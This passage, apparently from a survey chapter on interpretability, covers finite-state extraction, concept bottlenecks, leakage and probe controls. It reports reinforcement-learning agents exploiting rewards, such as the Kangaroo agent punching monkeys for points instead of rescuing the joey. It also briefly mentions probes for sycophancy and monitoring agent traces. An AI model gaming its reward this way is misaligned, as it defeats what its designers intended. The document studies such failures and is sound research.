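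Reconstruction error also measures the wrong thing. A large error in h is harmless if it leaves the action unchanged, while a small one can tip the agent into a different action. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Action Quantization*, prove a result of this kind for a neighbouring problem, reducing a robot's continuous range of movements to a small set. Two quite different movements may push an object to the same place, so it matters little if the small set contains only one of them. They show that the loss in the best achievable value is at most

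(L_r + γL_V) / (1 − γ) × B.

Here L_r and L_V measure how steeply the reward and the value can change, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight on future reward. B is the largest mismatch, at any state, between the outcomes the robot can bring about with the full range of movements and those it can bring about with the small set. A large mismatch at a single state is therefore enough to make the guarantee useless. The training method Sun and colleagues derive from this result compares outcomes instead of movements, but it still averages over recorded data, so it could also miss a rare state.

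Compression does not seem to lower the score in every case. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021), the compressed Space Invaders agents score 1,820, the same as the uncompressed agent scored in the earlier work.

### What minimisation hides

Danesh and colleagues object to the final step of the procedure, minimisation, because it preserves the machine's actions without regard to what its states mean. When they collected the screens that lead into a single state of a minimised Pong or Bowling machine, they found scenes that a person would consider quite different from one another. They could not work out what role such a state plays in the agent's strategy.

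Minimisation can also make an agent appear to use information it doesn't use. The transition table contains only what happened in the recorded games, so most of its cells are empty, and the minimiser can fill them in whatever way lets it merge more states. Suppose an agent performs a fixed sequence of three actions, and the screen differs slightly at each step, giving each step its own symbol. A machine with three states can reproduce the sequence if each symbol leads to the state for the action that came next. This machine appears to read the screen at every step, although the original machine never reacted to anything.

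This is another case of aliasing. The games were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same screens at the same times, and the recordings were equally consistent with an agent that reacts to the screen and one that counts steps. In one of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines, each of the 383 states had only one possible successor. After minimisation the machine had three states, and in all of them the next state depended on the observation. The smaller machine shows that Pong can be won without memory, but the original agent may still have used its memory.

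Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine instead and simplify only how it is drawn. They replace a run of states with no branches by a single arrow labeled with the run's length. They unroll loops the agent goes around only once, merge parallel arrows between the same two states, and collapse the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. The states that remain are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

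Differential attention is used to find out what the agent responds to at a decision point. It compares two screens that send the agent down different branches and divides the difference between their observation codes among the pixels. Functional pruning then tests whether a branch matters by removing it and forcing the machine down the most frequent branch instead. If the score stays within a set tolerance, the branch stays removed.

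| Task | States | Decision points | After pruning | In the minimised machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 |

Pruning removed every decision point in all seven Atari games that Danesh and colleagues studied, with no loss of score. These agents could have played just as well by replaying a fixed list of actions, though this doesn't show that they were ignoring what was on the screen. In a second Pong machine, one decision point remained before pruning, at the start of each round. Differential attention picked out the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each. It used the ball's starting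 position to choose a routine rather than tracking the ball through the round. Either routine would have won the point, so a feature can affect an agent's decisions without helping it win.

The method gives more natural explanations for simple control tasks with some randomness. In CartPole, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. The pruned machine mostly switches between a state that pushes left and a state that pushes right, depending on how fast the pole is falling and, in one direction, on its angle. It still gets the full score of 500. Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, is harder. Pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points, and the researchers could explain individual decisions but not the policy as a whole. When they added randomness to the Atari games, the machines consisted mostly of states that occurred in only one episode. Either the compression was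 inadequate or the agents had memorised many separate routines, and the experiments don't show which.

### Explaining a single decision

A finite-state machine describes a whole policy, but a bottleneck can also help explain a single decision by finding a small part of the input that is enough to predict it. *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a method, called VIBI. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the model stays unchanged.

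VIBI trains two new networks together, an explainer and an approximator. The explainer takes the whole input x and selects k pieces of it, such as words or small patches of an image. The approximator receives only the selected pieces t and predicts the trained model's output y. Training maximises a computable bound on the information bottleneck objective I(t; y) − β I(x; t). In one test, the trained model classified film reviews as positive or negative. For a negative review that it wrongly classified as positive, the five selected words included "enjoyable" and "exciting".

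Bang and colleagues measure faithfulness by how often the approximator gives the same answer as the model. The agreement rate depends on how strictly the selection is enforced. To make training possible, they multiply the unselected pieces by small numbers instead of zero, which leaks some information. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, with four patches of 4 by 4 pixels, the approximator agreed with the model 94.8% of the time with the leak, but only 77.5% when they set the unselected pieces to exactly zero. For an older method called L2X, which is VIBI without the information penalty, agreement fell from 95.3% to 65.0%. The lower figures are the ones to trust, because without the leak the prediction depends only on the pieces that a person sees.

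People also tried to guess the model's verdict on a film review from the five words. They were right 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words and at most 35.6% of the time with the other methods' words. They could answer positive, negative or neutral, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. VIBI's explanations were therefore better than the others but still not very informative.

Even with strict selection, an explainer can pass on its own answer through its choice of which inputs to select. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in L2X and a related method. When L2X could select only one pixel from an image of a digit, its approximator still recognised 96% of the digits. One pixel can't reveal which digit it belongs to, but the explainer receives the whole image, so it can recognise the digit itself and select a pixel in one place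 for a 3 and in another for a 7. The approximator then learns which positions stand for which digit. VIBI's penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out. Naming one of ten equally common digits takes about 3.3 bits. At the β of 0.1 that Bang and colleagues used, those bits add 3.3 to the objective and the penalty subtracts only 0.33, because the formula treats information in the choice of pixels the same as information in the pixels themselves.

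Jethani and colleagues also prove that such methods tend to leave out a feature that only determines which other features matter. In their example, a blood test checks for heart damage. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts the patient's survival, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may. An explainer can use the result to select the right image but leave the blood test out of its explanation. An agent that uses one feature to choose between two routines would pose the same difficulty.

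Their remedy, EVAL-X, scores the selections with a different predictor. They train it on inputs with a random half of the features deleted, so it never sees selections that depend on the content and can't learn a code. If it can't predict the answer from the selected pieces, the explanation doesn't contain the evidence it appears to.

### Where the method stands

Researchers still use the original quantised autoencoder. *A2* (2019) adapted it to agents with continuous controls, and *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) used it to extract controllers for planning under uncertainty. Other researchers now train agents with the bottleneck in place from the start, which Koul and colleagues could not do for Atari. The robot in *Remember what you did?* (2026) can use its past only through a memory code from a fixed list, because continuous memory made it generalise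 worse.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the three-valued units. They point out that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of units, that the memory cannot change at random, and that treating rounding as if it did nothing biases the training. Instead, the researcher chooses the number of memory states, and a network learns the probability of moving to each one. With three states, the controllers came close to the original agents on several large planning problems. In one, the agent reached its target with a probability of about 0.61 and its controller with 0.58. Software can calculate a controller's expected score exactly, but can only estimate the agent's from sample runs.

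A controller with only three memory states can still be hard to read, because it also has an entry for every observation, and one of these problems has 158,000 observations. Hudák and colleagues train a separate network to imitate the agent's recorded actions instead of inserting a bottleneck into the agent, so the controller may arrive at the same actions in a different way. On harder tasks, where one controller has to handle many variants of a problem, it sometimes performed much worse than the agent. In one such task the gap disappeared when they let the imitating network keep a continuous memory, so the limit on memory was responsible.

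The strongest results so far come from small tasks with exact rules. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained recurrent networks to do arithmetic by moving over a grid one cell at a time and writing symbols. To extract a machine, they group memory vectors that lie within a small distance of each other and treat each group as a state. If the groups give contradictory transitions, they halve the distance and start again. They have proofs that eight extracted machines carry out the intended procedure on inputs of any length. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a related approach, merging memory states once the network no longer distinguishes them.

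The proofs apply to the neural networks only under further assumptions. For machines extracted by grouping, the assumption is that no further run of the network would change the extracted machine. Papazov and colleagues support this assumption with tests, but they also show that tests can mislead. They built a 14-state machine that adds binary numbers of up to three digits exactly as the correct machine does, but stops too early on longer ones. They also prove that no general procedure can determine, for any two machines of this kind, how long the test inputs must be to guarantee that the machines always agree.

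For agents built on language models, recent work extracts state machines from logs of actions rather than from activations. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the last type of action the agent took, such as a search or an edit, which gives 7 to 43 states across twelve datasets. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort logged actions and observations into types before learning a machine from them. Such machines can be useful for monitoring. Cho and colleagues used theirs to predict which runs would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.94, meaning that in the best case a random failed run got a higher risk score than a random successful one 94% of the time. But a single machine also reproduced the action sequences of four different language models perfectly, so it seems to describe the tools and tasks the models shared, and it gives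 little information about which features any one model's decisions depend on.

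## Routing decisions through named concepts

The codes in a compressed agent have no names, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one means. A concept bottleneck starts from the names. It is a layer whose units stand for properties that people have named, such as the height of a ball, and every decision must pass through it:

input x → concepts c = g(x) → decision y = f(c).

The first part, g, estimates the concepts from the input. The second part, f, receives only those estimates. A person can look up the estimates behind any decision, or correct one of them and see whether the decision changes.

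Most concept bottlenecks classify images, but Delfosse and colleagues built Successive Concept Bottleneck agents (SCoBots) to play Atari games. An object extractor first turns the latest frames into a list of objects, with each object's class, size, colour, and current and previous coordinates. Fixed formulas then compute relations from the list, such as the distance between two objects along each axis or the speed of one object. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these relations. The researchers then train a decision tree to copy the network and use the tree to choose actions instead.

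The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one concept with a threshold. In one position in Skiing, for example, the tree steers right because the signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, but the networks did worse in only one. A network can compute a distance from two coordinates, which is hard for a tree because it compares one number at a time with a threshold.

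Across the nine games, SCoBots roughly matched ordinary deep agents, which learn from pixels, but the ordinary agents were not very strong. In the version of Kangaroo used for the comparison, they scored 790. The same kind of agent scored 13,297 in an older version, for which the researchers report no SCoBots score.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The SCoBots agent played well, averaging 17.2 out of 21. But Delfosse and colleagues found from its decision tree that it chose its moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

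This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the two heights had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide. Apparently nobody had noticed that the two features are very nearly aliased, although the game is one of the most widely used in the field.

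The problem had not been apparent in the ordinary deep agents. Researchers often inspect such agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles. A good player would watch all three, including the ball to return it and the opponent's paddle to aim past it.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The ball was still visible, but both the SCoBots agents and the deep agents fell to about the level of random play. The researchers fixed the SCoBots agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects. The resulting agent played Pong well without seeing the opponent, scoring 17.5 in the normal game, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

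### What the tree proved and what the altered game proved

The tree is the SCoBots agent's policy, so the agent's moves are based on the questions in it. Reading those questions is enough to prove that this agent used the distance between the paddles. It doesn't prove that the deep agents did, because they have different networks and learned from different inputs. It also doesn't prove which features the network behind the tree used. When two features nearly coincide, the tree can copy the network's actions by using one feature even if the network used the other.

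The deep agents' importance maps were equally consistent with two explanations. An agent might track the ball and watch the opponent's paddle to aim past it, or it might use the paddle to estimate where the ball is. The map highlights the paddle in both cases because the paddle affects the output.

Hiding the opponent tests which of the two accounts is correct. An agent that tracks the ball should still return it, even if it aims badly, while an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle should miss. The deep agents missed, which showed that they relied on the paddle.

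A deep network may fail on any picture that differs from its training images, but a second altered game removes most of this doubt. In this game the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. Every object looks normal, and only the link between the opponent's vertical position and the ball's is broken. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that this change also lowers the agents' scores. They say that altering the game is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. That seems too strong, since a researcher can also alter the network's activations, but looking at importance maps is clearly no substitute.

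Blüml and colleagues then created more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, most of them simpler than the originals. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. A lower score in a harder game might only reflect the difficulty, so they checked that people find the variations easy. About 130 people practised one of 15 games and then played a variation of it. On average, they improved in 13 of the 15 games. Deep agents mostly got worse, and even IMPALA, the best at coping with changes, lost more than half its score in ten games. The researchers chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often agents fail on simpler games in general.

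On a wider set of variations covering 17 games, SCoBots lost about 20%, the least of any agent type. They were largely unaffected by colour changes but still had trouble with many rule changes. Named concepts make it easier to find out that an agent relies on the wrong feature, but they don't prevent that reliance.

### When the reward is wrong

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. The SCoBots agent's decision tree showed that the agent stayed near the bottom and punched monkeys instead. The agent scored 2,777 points without completing the level, not far below the human score of 3,035.

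This resembles the Pong problem but has a different cause. Punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey, so the agent had learned the behaviour that earned the most reward. Removing a concept would not have changed that. Delfosse and colleagues instead added a reward for moving towards the joey, which they could write using the agent's own concepts. The new agent completed the level every time and scored 4,050.

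An extra reward written in readable concepts can still fail to produce the intended behavior. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to get it to ski down the slope.

### Choosing and detecting the concepts

Someone has to choose which concepts the agent gets and can easily leave out a useful one. In Boxing, the SCoBots agent scored 97 with the full set of concepts but only 69 after the researchers removed those they considered unimportant.

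In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate the choice of concepts. They call a concept decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions. This definition concerns what a good policy needs, which may differ from what a particular agent uses.

In their example, an agent on a loop of four squares earns 1 point per step on squares 1 and 3 and nothing on squares 2 and 4. At each step it can stay or move, and it can use only one yes-or-no concept to decide. If the concept is "the number is even", the agent can move when the answer is yes and stay when it is no. If the concept is "the number is divisible by 3", the agent can recognise square 3 but can't tell the other squares apart. To leave squares 2 and 4, it must also leave square 1, where it should stay. With later rewards discounted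 by 10% per step, its average total is 9.1, compared with 9.5 using the "even" concept.

In general, let ε be the largest difference, for any action, between the values of that action in two states that the concepts fail to separate. The agent then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy, where γ is again the weight on future reward. The algorithm of Raman and colleagues looks for the set of concepts that makes ε as small as possible, and it matched or beat sets chosen by hand. The bound itself is very loose. At γ = 0.99 it multiplies ε by 20,000, so it is more useful for comparing sets of concepts than for predicting how much an agent will lose.

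This would probably not have prevented the problem in Pong. The algorithm works from states sampled during play, and in those states the opponent's height distinguishes nearly the same situations as the ball's height. It also chooses from candidate concepts that a person or a language model has to supply.

The agent must then detect its concepts correctly. Delfosse and colleagues avoided most of this problem by reading the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. When they made the extractor miss 5% of objects and added errors of around 3 pixels to the positions, agents still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. But the agents in that test kept the neural network instead of the tree. High average accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Raman and colleagues prove that even very accurate concept detectors can make their few mistakes in the states where confusion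 does the most harm.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept unit may also carry information beyond what it is named for, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose an agent has to open the correct one of four doors, each equally likely, and its only concept is "the correct door is on the left". The unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and people read anything above 0.5 as a yes.

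| Correct door | On the left? | Output of the concept unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 |
| 3 | no | 0.2 |
| 4 | no | 0.1 |

The unit always detects "left" correctly, but its output also identifies the exact door. The agent can therefore open the correct door every time, whereas it would do so only half the time if it received just a correct yes or no.

A common measure of leakage compares the unit's output c with the true concept c*. In the form that *CBM-Bench* (2026) gives, it is

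max(0, I(c; y)/H(y) − I(c*; y)/H(y)),

where y is the correct answer. Here H(y) is 2 bits. The true concept provides 1 of them and the unit's output provides both, so the leakage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures how far the model's accuracy exceeds the best that the true concepts allow. In this example that is also 0.5.

Leakage also undermines corrections. Suppose a person replaces the unit's outputs with exact values, 1 for left and 0 for right. The agent will probably treat 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1, so it will open only doors 1 and 4. Its accuracy would then fall from 100% to 50%, even though every value the person entered was correct.

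Ordinary training encourages this. When the two parts of the model are trained together, the algorithm minimises a weighted sum of concept error and decision error. Compared with perfect outputs of 1 and 0, the outputs in the table add about 0.24 bits of concept error on average, but they remove a full bit of uncertainty about the door. Outputs of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01 would remove the same bit for only 0.02 bits of concept error, so increasing the weight on concept error doesn't reliably prevent this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes the general point that training a unit to predict a concept doesn't stop it from encoding other things.

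*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an image classifier whose unit for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped it classify the person as male. Such leakage is easy to miss because it does not lower a model's performance. One test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the model's concept estimates with the true concepts. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something besides the concepts. One model in that paper leaked strongly because its final part extracted the class from the exact values of the concept units.

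A model can have a low leakage score without basing its decisions on the right concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and an architecture called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM had almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. The Pong agent relied on the wrong feature, the distance between the paddles, but it would also score close to zero because the unit was correctly named and the fixed formulas computed only that distance.

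### Attempts to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is to train the second part of the model on the true concepts, which contain no hidden code that it could learn to use. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) calls this independent training. Its drawback is that the second part is not trained on the imperfect estimates it will receive in use.

Almudévar and colleagues apply an information bottleneck to each unit, penalising information irrelevant to its concept. In the door example, the penalty would push the unit's information content from 2 bits towards 1.

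Other researchers replace the numbers with language. *Chat-CBM* (2025) passes the concepts to a language model as words, and *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) passes a free-text caption. *Chat-CBM* prevents leakage because there are no decimals that could encode anything extra, but the language model receives less information when the list of concepts is incomplete.

Any method that strictly limits a model to its named concepts has a problem when the list of concepts is incomplete. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), this restriction can greatly reduce the model's accuracy. Some designs deliberately add unnamed units to carry whatever the list leaves out. Designers often have to choose between a model that performs well and one whose named concepts account for everything it does.

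### The cost in recent agents and language models

Recent results suggest that adding a concept bottleneck can have little effect on an agent's performance in games. *Prism* (2026) reports no measurable loss from adding one to agents that play Go. The agent with the bottleneck won every game against a standard Go program. The researchers then made it play random moves whenever a chosen concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4% of positions, the win rate fell to 51.8%. For the most common concept, active in 33% of positions, it fell by only 9.4 points. How often an agent uses a concept is therefore a poor guide to its importance. However, the test mainly shows where good moves matter, because random moves remove the agent's skill in those positions along with the concept.

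Language models need far more concepts, and nobody can list everything a text might be about. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard information the list doesn't cover. But *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports models that detect concepts in a prompt with accuracy within 1% of a Llama 3 model trained for that purpose. *Concept Layers* (2025) also reports adding concept layers to existing models without loss of performance.

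The largest test is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An automatic system labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model predicts a word, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. The model's last step is linear, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

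Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six other open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but they were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, and found that it reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

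However, this is not a strict bottleneck, because ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss. The three parts therefore always add up to the original state, and no information has to be lost. The researchers discourage the model from relying on ε by randomly deleting it during training. Concepts then account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the predictions, but this includes unnamed concepts, so the share from named concepts is smaller.

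Madsen and colleagues removed ε altogether from a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Random guessing gets 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. They kept ε in the final model.

They also tested a partial form of independent training, in which true concept labels sometimes replace the model's own estimates. In one version the share of true labels fell to half during training, and in the other it fell to zero. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words each concept promotes match its name. The average was about 3.7 for the first version and 2.6 for the second. The two versions did equally well on the measures of capability, so the weaker match in the second version could not be detected from those scores.

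## Training a probe and checking what it measures

Training a probe doesn't change the agent, whereas a concept bottleneck has to be part of the network. Probes are also quick to train. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained 1,272 of them in about 50 minutes. Finding out why a probe scores well takes more work, because the score may come from the input, the network's architecture, the probe itself or some other feature.

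### The procedure

1. Define the feature so that every recorded situation has exactly one value, and label the situations. The labels can come from the environment's internal state or from later events. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* labels each square of a Sokoban board with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never". The researchers could fill in these labels only after the episode had ended.
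2. Choose the layers and the position to read. The position may be one square of a grid or one word of a text. Each layer usually gets its own probe.
3. Run the agent and record the activations h together with the label y.
4. Set aside whole episodes or levels for testing. Consecutive steps are often nearly identical, so a random split of steps would put near-copies of the training examples into the test.
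5. Fit the probe on the remaining data and score it on the situations set aside. Anyone who picks the best of many layers should score that layer again on fresh data, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For each class k it has a list of weights wₖ, one per activation, and a constant bₖ. The probability it gives to class k is

p(k | h) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ),

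where wₖ · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights that minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖².

The first term is large when the probe gives low probability to the correct labels. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. With two classes, the formula reduces to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))). The weights w then define a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction depends only on how far the activations lie along that direction.

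*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a typical current method for training language-model probes to separate true statements from false ones. The researchers took 1,600 statements, half of them true, and recorded the activations at the last word-piece of each, in layers at least 40% of the way through the network. They rescaled every activation to mean 0 and variance 1, fitted a logistic regression with a strong penalty, and kept a layer's probe only if its training AUROC was at least 0.95. On held-out statements, the AUROC was 0.947 for one model and 0.966 for another.

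### When one label dominates

Accuracy can mislead when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose a probe has to label 1,000 squares as "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". The correct label is "never" for 900 squares, and each direction is correct for 25. Always guessing "never" gives 90% accuracy without using the activations.

The F1 score of a class combines precision P, the share of squares given that label that deserve it, with recall R, the share of squares deserving the label that get it:

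F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Always guessing "never" gives that class P = 0.9 and R = 1, so its F1 ≈ 0.947. Each of the four directions has an F1 of 0, because none is ever guessed. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five classes, here 0.947 / 5 ≈ 0.19.

A probe might correctly label 20 of the 25 squares for each direction and label the other five "never". If it also wrongly assigns each direction to 20 "never" squares, it gets 820 + 80 = 900 squares right, the same as the constant guess.

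| | Always "never" | Probe that finds most directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 for "never" | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| F1 for each direction | 0 | 0.62 |
| Macro F1 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

The Sokoban researchers used macro F1 for this reason, since an agent never steps onto most squares of many boards.

### Linear and larger probes

A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can miss a feature that the network encodes. Suppose one activation is 1 when the left lamp is lit and another is 1 when the right lamp is lit. No weighted sum of the two is high whenever exactly one lamp is lit and low otherwise. A probe with a hidden layer can detect when exactly one lamp is lit.

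Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, found a large gap in accuracy between linear probes and probes with one hidden layer. They trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Then they trained probes on the network's activations to tell whether each tile was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. In the best layer, linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% when they were trained on the same network before it had learned the game. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

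The network turned out to encode the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it is. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", and linear probes could then read the board. The original labels had created the two-lamp problem, because a tile is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) also found that a probe's success depends on what it is trained to predict, this time in a network that solves Sudoku. Linear probes for the contents of single cells never became perfect, while probes for the state of rows, columns and boxes had almost no error from the fourth layer on. So when a linear probe fails, other labels are worth trying as well as a larger probe.

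Sometimes a linear probe is not enough. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict a language model's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy, and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position in the text, reached 87.98%.

A larger probe may compute the feature itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. In principle, a large probe on the Othello network could learn the rules of the game and work out the board from the moves. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the usual argument for simple probes, which is that a classifier with little capacity can succeed only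 if the feature is already in the activations. This is a good reason to start with a linear probe, though it still needs controls.

### Probing the raw input

The simplest control is to train a classifier on the agent's observations instead of its activations. This helps avoid crediting the network with working out something that was already plain in the input. For text, researchers often train the classifier on word counts, weighted so that rare words count for more. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it outperforms both always guessing the most common label and a classifier trained on the text of the question.

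The gap between activation probes and word statistics varies widely. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), an activation probe clearly beat word statistics. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for flattering answers beat them by only 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC on one model and 0.03 to 0.08 on another. On the first model, the probes may have been detecting little more than typical phrases. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

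A different comparison can make the same probe look much better. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognise ten emotions and compared the best with several baselines:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Word statistics | 54.6% |
| Best activation probe | 63.6% |

The probe scores 53 points above the shuffled-label control but only 9 points above a baseline that uses only word statistics. The 9-point gap is the better estimate of what the network's processing adds.

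The baseline should also include any simple quantity that could stand in for the feature. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) predicts how settled an agent is on its next action. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values, but a baseline that used only length reached 0.644. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes whether a video model has seen enough to answer a question, and requires the probe to beat a baseline that uses only elapsed time, since later moments in a video usually contain more of the evidence. Its software also measures how well each simple quantity of this kind predicts the label, and does not build the dataset if any of them predicts it too well.

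If a probe trained on the activations scores only slightly better than one trained on the raw input, the activations may still encode the feature. A good Pong agent, for example, should encode the ball's position even though it is visible on the screen. But the probe's score gives no reason to think that the network did more than pass this information along.

### Probing an untrained network

A probe usually beats chance even on a network with the agent's architecture but random weights, because random layers mix up the input but preserve some of the information in it. Comparing the trained network with this baseline helps researchers avoid attributing to training what the architecture does anyway.

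In the Othello study, this control also shows that the larger probe was not computing the board by itself. On the untrained network, adding a hidden layer hardly reduced the error, which stayed above 25%. If the probe could compute the board from any record of the moves, it should have done much better there.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran the same search for features on trained and untrained language models. Trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and untrained models scored 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between input words that survive random mixing. A researcher who compared the trained models only with chance would overstate how much they had learned.

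*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making this comparison a formal statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found an apparent response to emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple probe could use the model's activations to predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends testing a finding against randomised networks. It also suggests randomising only one block of layers or stopping training partway, which helps to show which part of the network, or which stage of training, produced the information.

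### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much a probe could learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. Some words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe might just recognise each word and memorise its label. To measure this, they randomly gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

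| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its slightly better score on the real task is little evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised most of the random labels, so low capacity doesn't guarantee that a probe won't memorise. Using far fewer hidden units helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

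Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because the words are easier to recognise there.

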